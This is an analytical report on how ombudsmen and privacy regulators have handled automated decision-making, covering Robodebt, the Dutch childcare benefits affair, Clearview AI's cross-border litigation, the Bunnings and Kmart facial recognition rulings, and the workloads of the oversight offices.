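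Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$13,000 in total. She then loses her job, goes on benefits for the second half and truthfully reports no earnings. If the employer's records show her as employed all year, the software divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns her A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned over A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights and owes A$2,600. A 10 percent "recovery fee" brings the bill to A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

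Correct employment dates don't always prevent this. A casual worker may have a job all year but get shifts in only some fortnights, and averaging attributes earnings to him in the fortnights he didn't work.

Under the old manual process, the department found about 300,000 mismatches a year. Its staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most suspicious, and could require employers to supply pay records. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), reported that the department expected to make about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. It had also stopped asking employers for records, so people had to find their own payslips from as far back as 2010.

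### What the Ombudsman found in 2017

Between November 2016 and January 2017, the Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about the system. Glenn opened an own-motion investigation and told several complainants' stories in his report.

| Complainant | What went wrong | First debt | After reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms D | She had payslips but couldn't see how to enter her pay for each fortnight | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 |
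| Mr S | He confirmed the yearly total because it was correct | A$3,777.43 | Zero |
| Ms H | The data showed a full year's work, but she said she had left in November | A$5,874.53 | Zero |
| Ms G | The debt notice reached her days before she gave birth | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 |
| Ms B | The letters went to her parents' address while she was abroad | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 |

Reassessment cut these five debts from a total of A$16,211 to A$1,210. People with badly wrong debts are more likely to complain, so the cases aren't typical, but they show how large the errors could be.

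Glenn criticised much of the system's design. The early letters left out the helpline number and didn't explain averaging. He thought it unfair to make people collect evidence from years ago when the department had the power to get it. He also found that the department had never estimated how many debts would be too high. The department had already responded to some of his office's concerns by sending the first letters by registered post and no longer adding the recovery fee automatically. It accepted all eight of his recommendations.

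On the central question, however, Glenn was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS", the department. This is nearly true by definition, since the software did the arithmetic correctly. But benefit law depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight, and the finding doesn't settle whether an average can prove those earnings.

Glenn also rejected claims that the system had a 20 percent error rate. He said this was the share of people who owed nothing once they had explained the mismatch, and that the share was similar under the old manual process. He described the figure correctly, but it left out everyone who never replied and everyone whose debt was real but too large, so it was a poor measure of how often averaging went wrong. The department's own 2015 pilot was better evidence. According to the later royal commission, in extracts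 published as Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the pilot suggested that about 60 percent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

### What the departments kept from him

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, the policy department, had advised that using averages to calculate benefits might be inconsistent with social security legislation. Glenn's office asked for this kind of legal advice in February 2017. According to Government News' *DSS public servants involved in deception of Ombudsman*, the department left the 2014 advice out of its reply.

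The department later supplied the advice along with newer advice from 2017. It falsely told the Ombudsman that the scheme had changed since 2014, and withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that it had not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives these details and concludes that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the department, engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer her for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

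Jason McNamara, an official at Human Services, admitted to the royal commission that he had been trying to influence the Ombudsman, and the commission heard that senior figures "effectively co-wrote" the Ombudsman's report, according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022).

The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, also blamed the Ombudsman's office. The office had the power to demand documents under threat of penalty, but it only made requests because it assumed public servants would answer honestly. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reported that Glenn's draft had raised questions about the scheme's legality that the final version left out. He told the commission that he'd had doubts at the time and should have referred the matter to a tribunal. Although the deception explains why he didn't see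 the whole file, it doesn't explain why he kept his doubts out of the report.

The robodebt royal commission concluded that the ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good" because the scheme's supporters could use it to deflect criticism, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, used the ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

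The office raised the legal question again in 2018 and received more reassurances. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019), by then Michael Manthorpe, said he was pleased with the "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations. Five months later the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law.

### Redress and new powers

In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

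The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including several about the Ombudsman. Parliament acted on the two main ones in February 2025, in a law that the attorney-general, Mark Dreyfus (2025), in *Action to stop Robodebt happening again*, presented as protection against a repeat of the scheme. As described in the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*, the bill did two things:

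- Agency heads and their staff must use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, including with preliminary inquiries and with checks on whether they carried out earlier recommendations.
- The Ombudsman's staff can search and copy an agency's electronic records, remotely if necessary, and an official who fails to give them reasonable help commits an offence.

An agency can refuse remote access for security reasons, but it must then show the records in person. The government expected agencies to give access only to relevant systems. Iain Anderson, the current Ombudsman, replied that his office has to decide what is relevant, because Robodebt had shown the risk of leaving that decision to an agency.

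Civil Liberties Australia called the changes piecemeal because the Ombudsman still can't decide complaints or force an agency to change its mind. Matthew Groves, a law professor, replied that the changes were a small part of wider reforms, which included a new review tribunal. Both have a point. Investigators with direct access to the legal files could probably have found the 2014 instructions themselves, but no new power would have made Glenn publish his doubts. The commission's proposal that the Ombudsman log every communication with an agency under investigation might help with that, because a record of who asked for each edit would make it harder to delete something quietly.

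The government has made less progress on automated decisions. The commission wanted it to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government, publish business rules and algorithms, and give a body the power to audit automated systems for fairness, bias and ease of use. In July 2026 the government was still proposing to write the framework.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Toeslagen, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority, pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance. In July 2014 it decided to stop paying about 232 families who used the same childminding agency, from 1 September. A fraud team had picked up signs of abuse, and inspectors had found gaps in the records of the agency and several childminders. They had not established that any particular family had claimed wrongly.

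The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, began an investigation after a lawyer for some of the parents complained in February 2016. His investigators, as van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder explained in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017), compared what happened with the order of steps in the law:

1. The office asks the parent for the missing evidence.
2. It sends a reminder.
3. It may suspend payments if there is a serious and concrete sign of abuse.
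4. It ends the benefit if the claim turns out to be unlawful.

Toeslagen started with step 4, then asked for evidence and skipped the other two steps. It said that parents might otherwise have fabricated documents. Van Zutphen answered that this risk exists at every stage and doesn't justify punishing people first.

Parents could generally keep the benefit only if they had paid their childcare bills in full, which most couldn't do without the benefit. Toeslagen therefore also reclaimed the payments for January to August, and in many cases those for 2012 or 2013. Its computer system rejected new applications that started on 1 September because it had recorded that date as the end of the old claim. Toeslagen said the system would have accepted 2 September, but nobody told the parents. The parents filed 390 objections, and Toeslagen missed the legal deadline on 41 percent of them, by an average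 of 18 months.

In his August 2017 report, Van Zutphen called the treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended an apology and compensation. Unlike Glenn, he identified the main wrong, but his report came almost three years after Toeslagen stopped the payments, when many of the parents had long been in financial trouble. In its reply of 7 November, *Uw rapport “Geen powerplay maar fair play”* (2017), the Belastingdienst, the tax authority, conceded that it had paid too little attention to the parents. It said that in July 2016 it had stopped ending benefits while an investigation was under way. It also said it would give clearer reasons and apply a recent ruling by the Council of State, the highest administrative court, to other families in the group. It limited its apologies to individual parents, for example when an objection succeeded. It offered no general compensation, though parents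 could file their own claims for damages, and it maintained that about half of them had no right to the benefit.

Within a month of the report, officials were considering the legal consequences of apologising, according to a memo to the responsible minister, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang* (2017). A reply from the tax authority in May 2018, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Belastingdienst, 2018), shows that the ombudsman was still asking about apologies that April. The Dutch tax publisher Nextens reported that van Zutphen later asked again for a solution for the families, after the Council of State had ruled on another of their cases.

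The first families received compensation in December 2019, more than two years after the report and five years after Toeslagen stopped the payments. By then it was clear that the problem was much larger. Toeslagen had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or reclaimed large sums over small mistakes. The government promised €30,000 to each affected parent and resigned over the affair in January 2021. Officials were still handling claims for further damages in 2025.

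The Dutch ombudsman's 2017 findings were limited to how officials had treated one group of parents. In 2020 the Dutch privacy authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality, including in a model that scored applications for risk.

### What carries over to AI

Neither system resembled today's AI. Robodebt divided one number by another, and the Dutch model produced a statistical score to help staff choose which applications to check. In the case of the 232 families, people made the damaging decision themselves. The technology was easy enough to understand, and the most important question about Robodebt was more legal than technical.

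In a paper on what made Robodebt different, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office listed first the change in how the department established facts and in the quality of the information it was prepared to act on. A language model could cause the same problem in the city housing department. It might wrongly record, when summarising a man's application, that he has unpaid rent, and the department might then reject him unless he proves otherwise. As with averaging, the department would be treating a guess as a fact and leaving the person to disprove it.

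The New South Wales Ombudsman took a similar view in a 2021 report that Barnold Law (2021) quotes. The Ombudsman said that automation is not in itself maladministration and may make decisions more accurate and consistent, but that an agency may be guilty of maladministration if it designs or uses automation in a way that is contrary to administrative law.

AI errors are harder to find than Robodebt's. Anyone with the payslips could redo Robodebt's sums on paper, and the mistake followed the same rule every time. A language model might misread one application in fifty for no obvious reason, so a handful of complaints may not reveal a common cause. An investigator would need to check a large sample of decisions against the original documents, including decisions that nobody disputed. In 2017, Glenn similarly proposed that the department test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people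 who had never replied.

Having a person involved doesn't guarantee a proper check either. Ms D told Glenn's office that she had asked for a reassessment online and received a text message at 2 a.m. the next day saying that the decision stood. An expert recalculated her debt only after she handed in her payslips and asked again.

### Finding problems nobody complains about

Robodebt produced complaints because people received a bill, but many automated decisions are less visible. Munish Ramlal, the ombudsman for the Amsterdam area, wrote to colleagues around the world about this in February 2026. In his *Letter of Concern* (Ombudsman Metropool Amsterdam, 2026), Ramlal wrote that people complain about the effects of digitalisation, such as an algorithm that keeps selecting them for checks or a chatbot's wrong answer that the government fails to correct, and rarely about digitalisation itself.

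So the office has to recognise a software problem in a complaint that doesn't mention software. A man who complains that the city has inspected his home three times may not know that the city used a risk score to select him. If the office only asks whether the inspectors behaved properly, it will probably miss the reason for the visits. Ramlal thinks ombudsmen react too late and should invest in expertise now. He has proposed shared principles for digital fairness, but he is less sure how ombudsmen should work alongside the new AI regulators.

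The New South Wales Ombudsman has tried to identify automated systems before people complain about them. In 2024 the office published a map of those used by the state's departments and councils, based on a survey. A complaints officer can use such a map to check whether software was involved in a decision, even if the letter to the citizen doesn't mention it. But a survey depends on agencies reporting their own systems, and Robodebt is a good reason not to rely on self-reporting alone. An agency may also not think of a spreadsheet or a purchased scoring tool as automated decision-making.

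Even with a map, an office can examine only a few systems in depth. The NSW Ombudsman's *Casebook January 2026* (2026) reports 8,492 actionable complaints in the second half of 2025 and four completed investigations into maladministration. Most complaints don't need a formal investigation, but an office that completes so few has to choose carefully which systems to investigate.

In October 2026 the European Network of Ombudsmen published a code of good practice for ombudsman offices on their own use of technology, including AI (International Ombudsman Institute, 2026). The code could make an office more credible when it criticises a ministry's chatbot, but it doesn't set rules for the ministry. The New South Wales office has published a paper on complaints that people write with generative AI.

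### Strengths and limits

The office's main advantage is that anyone can use it. Ms B needed no lawyer and did not have to prove that the system discriminated against her or misused her data. Complaints like hers also give investigators details that official documents leave out, such as the lack of a phone number to call.

Ombudsmen can also look beyond one person's case. The Council of State's March 2017 ruling concerned a single family, but van Zutphen investigated all 232 families and persuaded the tax authority to reconsider the other cases in light of the ruling. He could also see that the mistake wasn't isolated, because his office had found in 2016 that the same benefits office had treated 3,745 families similarly harshly.

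The power to compel documents helps only if the office uses it. An agency asked for its "policy" on an AI system may provide a reassuring summary, even when the instructions to the model, the test results and staff emails about errors contradict it. Australia's new power to search electronic records directly should help, though the Ombudsman expects to use it only when necessary.

The office has much less influence over the remedy. Both governments accepted the recommendations that cost little, such as clearer letters and better procedures. The Dutch tax authority refused the expensive one, and van Zutphen could only ask again. An ombudsman's recommendations work best when an agency is willing to admit a mistake, and are much weaker when its budget relies on expected savings from the system, as the Australian government's did with Robodebt.

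Ombudsman offices' restriction to public bodies also matters more as agencies buy AI from private companies. An ombudsman can tell a housing department to stop using a ranking tool, but generally can't order its maker to fix it for other customers. In an inquiry into the energy use of general-purpose models, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, could examine how the European Commission dealt with the subject, but not investigate the companies that make the models. According to the International Ombudsman Institute, she closed the inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to keep improving the technical means for companies to estimate their models' energy use.

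An ombudsman who doubts that an automated system is lawful can sometimes ask a tribunal to decide. Australian law allows this, and a ruling in 2017 might have ended Robodebt two years earlier. Offices without this power can at least publish their doubts, so that the people affected and their lawyers can challenge the system in court.

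## Do their decisions hold up in court and across borders?

Government agencies can decline an ombudsman's recommendations, so these disputes rarely reach a judge. Companies respond to binding orders by obeying, challenging or ignoring them. Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police, has spent years arguing that other countries' privacy laws don't apply to it. The Australian retailer Bunnings accepted that the Privacy Act applied to its shops but disputed what the Act allowed.

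### A database of faces from everywhere

Clearview's software searches public websites such as Facebook, YouTube and Instagram and copies the faces it finds, along with each page's title and link. It converts every face into a vector, a set of numbers that describes its features. When a police officer uploads a suspect's photo, the program returns images with similar vectors and links to the pages they came from. By 2023 Clearview had collected about 30 billion images without asking the people in them for consent.

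The privacy authorities of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta began jointly investigating Clearview in early 2020, after the press reported that it was offering its service to Canadian clients. Clearview left the Canadian market that July. In February 2021 the four offices recommended that it stop collecting facial images of people in Canada and delete those it had. Clearview replied that this was unjustified and impossible. The federal office had no power to go further, as the law firm Gowling WLG notes, but the three provincial offices issued orders.

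### Can a province regulate a company that has left?

Clearview challenged all three orders. The British Columbia case has gone furthest. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal for British Columbia unanimously upheld the order in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026).

A Canadian province can regulate an outside company only if the company has a "real and substantial connection" to the province. Clearview accepted that it had one while it was marketing to clients in British Columbia, but argued that the connection ended when it left. The court disagreed, because otherwise any company could escape an investigation by leaving halfway through.

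It was harder to decide whether British Columbia could regulate what Clearview did after July 2020, when the company had no clients in the province but was still collecting images of faces there. Clearview argued that its software collects images regardless of location, so any from British Columbia were incidental. The court instead found that access to the province was essential to Clearview's business, because the business depends on collecting faces from the whole world and the company said it couldn't exclude British Columbia.

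Clearview also warned that, on this reasoning, a single photograph would subject a company to the province's law. The court answered that the case concerned the systematic collection of billions of images. Nor did it object to several regulators pursuing the same company, since the Supreme Court of Canada had already accepted this for cross-border securities fraud.

I find the court's reasoning persuasive, though it leaves open how much collection is enough. It also seems to cover a developer that trains a language model on text collected in much the same way from across the open web. Such a developer could no longer defend itself by saying it had no office or customers in the province when it gathered the data.

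Clearview also argued that the commissioner's order was too vague to enforce because it required the company to make its "best efforts" to stop collecting data and delete what it had. In litigation in Illinois, Clearview had agreed to take steps to stop collecting images of residents' faces and to block searches of those it held. It told the commissioner that it couldn't do the same for British Columbia but didn't explain why. The court thought it reasonable to require Clearview to work out with the commissioner what it could do.

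In April, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal in *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

### Alberta and freedom of expression

In Alberta, Clearview also argued that the province's privacy act violated its freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It objected to the narrow definition of "publicly available" information, which companies can collect without consent. On 8 May 2025 Justice Colin Feasby refused to quash the commissioner's order (Torys, 2025) but agreed with part of the Charter argument. The definition left out most of what people post online, so the act restricted ordinary search engines as well as Clearview. He struck down part of the regulation, according to a summary on Mondaq.

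The order stood because the commissioner had also found that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for collecting the images of faces, and a company needs one whether or not it needs consent. For that reason, privacylawyer.ca (2025), a Canadian legal blog, argues that the judge didn't have to decide the Charter question.

The ruling could matter more to other AI companies than to Clearview. A developer that scrapes public posts in Alberta can now argue that it doesn't need consent, and would then have to defend only its purpose. Building a chatbot is a much easier purpose to defend than building a face database for police. Consent was the main issue that Alberta's office left unresolved in the ChatGPT investigation.

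British Columbia has a similar definition of "publicly available", but the result there differs. Its appeal court held that judges can use the Charter to interpret a statute only when the wording is ambiguous, and found this wording clear. Alberta OIPC's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), the commissioner's record of the Alberta case, lists an appeal for 9 October 2026.

### Britain's tribunals change their answer

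Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. More than four years later, no tribunal has decided whether the company broke the law, because the litigation has been only about whether the law applies to it.

The UK GDPR applies to a company with no British office if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. It doesn't apply to some activities that were always outside EU law, such as a state's own national security work. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that Clearview's use of data was related to monitoring people in Britain but fell under this exception. Clearview's clients were all police and security agencies outside the UK and the EU, or their contractors, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

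On 6 October 2025, the Upper Tribunal reversed this in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*. It held that the exclusion covers activities that states have reserved to themselves, and doesn't extend to a private company merely because its clients are foreign states. It also read "monitoring" broadly, so software that automatically collects, sorts and stores people's data for possible later profiling can count, even if no human is watching. A company can also be covered if its work relates to monitoring by its clients. The tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the merits of the fine and the order.

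Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The main questions are whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states takes it outside the law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The charity Privacy International, which supports the regulator, argues that Clearview loses outright if the court finds that the company itself monitors behaviour. Clearview says that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

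The argument about foreign police has some merit, because a British regulator should not supervise how another country's detectives find suspects. But the order concerns Clearview's database, which the company builds before any detective searches it. Clearview also told the Canadian offices that the police, not the company, cause any harm to people its searches identify. That claim is hard to reconcile with treating the company's work as part of policing.

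### Orders and fines without payment

In 2021, Australia's regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and delete the ones it had. In 2023 a tribunal agreed that the Privacy Act applied, because gathering images from Australia was part of the company's business even after it stopped offering trials to Australian police. Clearview dropped its appeal. A year later the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that she would not pursue the company further, although the order still stood.

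The Dutch privacy authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in September 2024 and threatened penalties of up to €5.1 million more if it didn't comply. Clearview called the decision unenforceable. It never filed a formal objection, so it lost its right to appeal.

| Place | Decision | Result of legal challenges | Paid or obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Order to stop collecting and delete, 2021 | Tribunal agreed that the law applied, 2023 | No public confirmation of deletion |
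| Canada, federal | Recommendations, 2021 | None | Clearview left the market and rejected the rest |
| British Columbia | Order to stop serving clients, stop collecting and delete, 2021 | Courts upheld the order in 2024 and 2026; Clearview sought a further appeal | No clients there since 2020; no sign of deletion |
| Alberta | Similar order, 2021 | Court upheld the order in 2025 but struck down part of the regulation; appeal listed for October 2026 | No clients there since 2020; no sign of deletion |
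| Quebec | Similar order, 2021 | Clearview challenged it | No clients there since 2020; no sign of deletion |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine and deletion order, 2022 | Tribunals disagreed in 2023 and 2025; Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026 | Fine not payable during the appeals |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine and order, 2024 | Clearview lost its right to appeal | No known payment |

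The Dutch fine has the firmest legal standing of these decisions, but it has had no more visible effect than the others. France, Italy and Greece have each fined Clearview €20 million, and none of the four fines is known to have been paid. The company has no offices or bank accounts in these countries for authorities to seize, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect other countries' fines.

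Regulators and campaigners have therefore begun to look at Clearview's managers. The Dutch authority said it was considering whether it could hold the directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives, who might face arrest if they travel to Europe. Neither approach has produced a public result.

### Bunnings and the milliseconds

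Bunnings, a hardware chain, used facial recognition in 63 stores in Victoria and New South Wales between 2018 and 2021. Cameras captured the face of everyone who came in, and software compared it with a list of people whom the company linked to violence, theft or other serious incidents. If there was no match, the system deleted the facial data within milliseconds.

Bunnings argued that it held the facial data too briefly to count as collecting information. Kind disagreed in her decision, published in November 2024. The system had to capture a face and turn it into numbers to compare it, and the Act does not exempt information that a company holds only briefly. If it did, a company with fast enough computers could scan any number of people without the Act applying.

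The Privacy Act generally requires consent to collect biometric data. A company doesn't need consent if it reasonably believes the collection is necessary to prevent a serious threat to someone's safety, and asking for consent would be unreasonable or impracticable. A similar exception covers suspected serious wrongdoing. Kind considered whether the system worked, whether Bunnings had less intrusive options and whether the benefit justified the intrusion. She concluded that scanning everyone to find a few people was disproportionate. She also found that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the system. She ordered the company not to repeat the practice, but could not fine it herself.

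The Administrative Review Tribunal partly reversed her decision in February 2026. It agreed that Bunnings had collected the faces, however briefly, and that its notices, privacy policy and internal procedures were inadequate. But it ruled that Bunnings was entitled to use the technology without consent for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting staff and customers from violence. The tribunal gave more weight than Kind had to the scale of the threat to staff and to the system's design, which deleted nearly all faces immediately.

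Deleting face data quickly did not exempt Bunnings from the Act, but it helped the company show that its system was proportionate. This seems right, because a shopper loses less privacy when her face data is deleted within milliseconds than when it is kept, although the system still checks her against a list without her permission.

### Kmart, and what the ruling settled

Kmart used facial recognition in 28 stores between 2020 and 2022 to catch people returning goods fraudulently. Kind found in September 2025 that this also broke the Act. Kmart had scanned everyone who entered, although only a few could have been planning refund fraud. The system was of limited use against this fraud, and Kmart had less intrusive ways to prevent it.

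The two cases suggest that preventing assaults can justify scanning every customer but preventing refund fraud probably can't, although the tribunal ruled only on Bunnings. A chain that wants to use one system for both purposes has the same difficulty as the New Zealand supermarkets, which put thieves and violent offenders on a single watchlist.

The ruling helps retailers on necessity. They need a reasonable belief that facial recognition is necessary, supported by evidence about the threat, how well the system works and the alternatives. They don't have to prove that it is the only way to protect staff. A retailer that installs cameras first and looks for reasons afterwards will struggle to meet this test. The ruling is less helpful on proportionality because it doesn't set a threshold for how much violence is enough or how large a watchlist can be. It also doesn't bind the courts.

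The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) updated its guidance on facial recognition in mid-2026, after the ruling. In earlier guidance, issued alongside the Bunnings decision, it had told retailers to assess necessity and proportionality, be open with customers, test for bias and review the system regularly. If the guidance differs from the tribunal's reading of the Act, a retailer can rely on the tribunal's reading.

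Bunnings did better than Clearview did in British Columbia partly because the two companies received different kinds of review. The Canadian judges decided for themselves whether the province had jurisdiction, but on the meaning of the privacy act they asked only whether the commissioner's reasoning was reasonable. The Australian tribunal considers the evidence and makes the decision again, so a regulator can lose there without having made an obvious mistake. This makes the OAIC's findings less secure, but it also means that an independent body has thoroughly tested any finding that survives, such as the one about milliseconds.

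### Europe's lead authorities

The EU tries to avoid parallel cases like the Canadian ones through the "one-stop shop". Suppose a woman in Greece complains about a chatbot whose maker has its main European office in Dublin.

1. The Greek authority passes the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority, which investigates.
2. The commission sends a draft decision to the other authorities whose residents the case affects. They have four weeks to object.
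3. If the commission doesn't accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute by a vote that binds everyone.
4. The commission issues the final decision, which applies across the EU. The company can challenge it in the Irish courts. If the authorities reject the complaint, the Greek authority issues the rejection, so the woman can challenge it in Greece.

The company gets one decision instead of 27, and a small country's authority can influence a case against a company it could not investigate alone. Objections from other countries can also make a decision tougher. In December 2020 Ireland's authority proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for poor transparency. After other authorities objected, the final fine, in 2021, was €225 million.

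The other authorities mostly have to wait for the lead authority, which in large technology cases is often Ireland's. The delay is especially serious for AI because a company may replace a model before the authorities agree on a draft decision. From April 2027, an EU regulation adopted in 2025 will generally give lead authorities 12 to 15 months to finish an investigation, with extra time for complex cases.

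The system also gives companies some control over who regulates them. Italy's fine on OpenAI failed in court because OpenAI had opened an Irish office before the Italian authority reached its decision. Clearview has no European office and therefore no lead authority, so four countries could each fine it separately. This leaves Clearview formally more exposed than OpenAI, but unlike OpenAI, it doesn't have to deal with a regulator that can enforce its decisions against it.

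### What makes an order work

Local assets and staff make the clearest difference to whether a regulator can enforce its decisions. Bunnings and Kmart have hundreds of shops in Australia, and a court there could penalise them if they defied the regulator. Both had switched off their facial recognition systems before Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind published her findings. But local assets don't guarantee quick payment. Ireland has collected only a small part of the billions of euros it has fined technology companies, because a court has to confirm each fine and most of the large ones are under appeal.

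A company without local assets may still obey if it wants local customers. In 2023, OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month to get back into Italy. Threatening to shut a company out of the market works badly when it wants people's data rather than their business. Clearview could give up its Canadian clients and lose little, because it needs Canadians' photographs, which it can collect from anywhere. The same problem could arise with developers who train models on web data and then publish the weights, since they may have no local service to block.

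Where neither condition holds, an office needs help from a court that the company can't ignore. Clearview couldn't dismiss cases in American courts as foreign, so a case in Illinois got it to change its practices. A separate class action ended in a settlement, approved by a federal judge in March 2025, that gave the people in the database a claim to 23 percent of the company's value.

Canada's federal commissioner has no power to issue orders, so he must ask a court for them. In August 2026 he asked the Federal Court to order Google to remove certain results from searches after the company rejected his recommendations, according to Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case*. If he wins, Google, which has offices and a large advertising business in Canada, will find the order much harder to refuse than Clearview found his recommendations.

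An office can also act against a foreign company's local customers, which are within its jurisdiction. Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview, and Canada's federal commissioner found that year that the national police had broken the law by using it. Such decisions can stop a country's police from using Clearview, but Swedes and Canadians remain in its database, where police in other countries can still search for them.

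## Do these offices have the staff and technical skill?

To defend a decision in court, an office needs evidence of how an AI system works, and staff with the time and skill to collect it. Staff have less time now because several offices received about 50% more complaints than in the previous year, partly because of AI.

### Caseloads and budgets

The Australian budget and staffing figures below come from IDM's *Funding Squeeze hits OAIC as Privacy Reforms Land*. The other figures come from the offices' own reports and press releases, including Data Protection Commission (2026), OAIC (2026) and European Ombudsman (2026).

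| Office | Workload | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45% | €29.1 million in 2025, about €1 million more than in 2024 | 295 at the end of 2025, up from 251 a year earlier |
| Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) | Privacy complaints up 60% in 2025–26, from 3,295 the year before | A$36.6 million for 2026–27, down 8% | Funding for 175, down from 176 |
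| European Ombudsman | 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% | €15.6 million in 2025 | 75 posts |

The Irish total overstates the number of disputes, because the commission counts many requests for advice as cases. According to the Data Protection Commission's annual report, 3,385 cases went on to formal complaint handling in 2025. The commission concluded 2,569 complaints, about 800 fewer than entered formal handling. The Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) reported that only a quarter of the commission's staff, roughly 74 people, deal directly with complaints, and that the commission was on course to pass 20,000 cases in 2026.

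The commission imposed €530.8 million in fines in 2025, about 18 times its own funding, but any money it collects goes to the state, so the fines don't pay for more investigators.

Australia's office is under more pressure, because its budget is shrinking while its duties grow. It handles freedom of information as well as privacy. More than 100,000 small businesses came under the Privacy Act on 1 July 2026. The office must register a children's online privacy code by 10 December, the day the disclosure duty for automated decisions takes effect. Privacy experts have warned that long-standing underfunding could undermine enforcement (Maguire, 2026, *Australian privacy watchdog sees growing workload, shrinking budget*).

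The OAIC has become more efficient. In the nine months to March 2026 it closed 2,637 privacy complaints, 38 percent more than in the same period a year earlier, and the average time to close one fell from 7.6 months to 5.5, according to its June report on case management (OAIC, 2026). But it received 3,948 complaints in those nine months, and the average does not include complaints that are still open. In February, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind wrote that her office was unlikely to make much progress on a new complaint for six to 12 months, iTnews reported in *Privacy watchdog to refocus on "systemic harms and market practices"*.

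Kind has also raised the threshold for investigating individual complaints so that staff can concentrate on widespread harm. This is a sensible way to use 175 people, and it probably suits AI, where one faulty system can affect thousands. But a minor complaint may be the first sign of such a fault. For example, if an office sets aside a tenant's complaint about her score, it may not find out that the scoring tool is wrong about everyone in her building.

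### Complaints written with AI

The European Ombudsman believes that part of its increase in complaints comes from AI tools that suggest the office to people who have trouble with the EU administration. The problem is worse for the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees only EU institutions. Complaints to his office rose from 555 in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. The Supervisor linked the growth to AI tools and to complaints about private companies and national authorities, which are outside his mandate. Most of the complaints were inadmissible, but staff still had to read them.

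People also use AI to write their complaints. Irish staff can sometimes tell because the complainant has pasted in both the prompt and the chatbot's whole reply. The commission says AI can help people write clearly but often leads to inaccurate or invalid complaints. Commissioner Dale Sunderland advised people to "submit something short and to the point".

The extra work that chatbots create for these offices is easier to measure than the benefit. A chatbot may help someone with poor English or little confidence make a valid complaint that she would otherwise have given up on, which matters to offices that depend on complaints to find problems. But little of the extra work concerns AI systems. In Ireland, 42 percent of complaints are about how organisations respond to people who ask for their own data, and most of these start with another problem, such as a dispute with an employer or poor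 customer service.

Some offices now use AI to help with their workload. The European Ombudsman is testing a model run by the European Commission for summarising documents and improving drafts, but doesn't let it assess or prioritise complaints. The OAIC had said that it used no AI, but revised its public statement in October 2026 to disclose that it uses AI in case management, including for summaries, according to APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*. The OAIC rules out using AI to make statutory decisions. Summaries carry some risk too, since an investigator who reads only the summary may miss details that the software left out.

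### What an AI investigation involves

Suppose a privacy authority wants to know how the city's housing tool uses applicants' information and whether it treats them fairly. It could read the maker's documents, question the engineers, test the tool without inside access, inspect the training data, or run its own tests with access to the model and its surrounding software.

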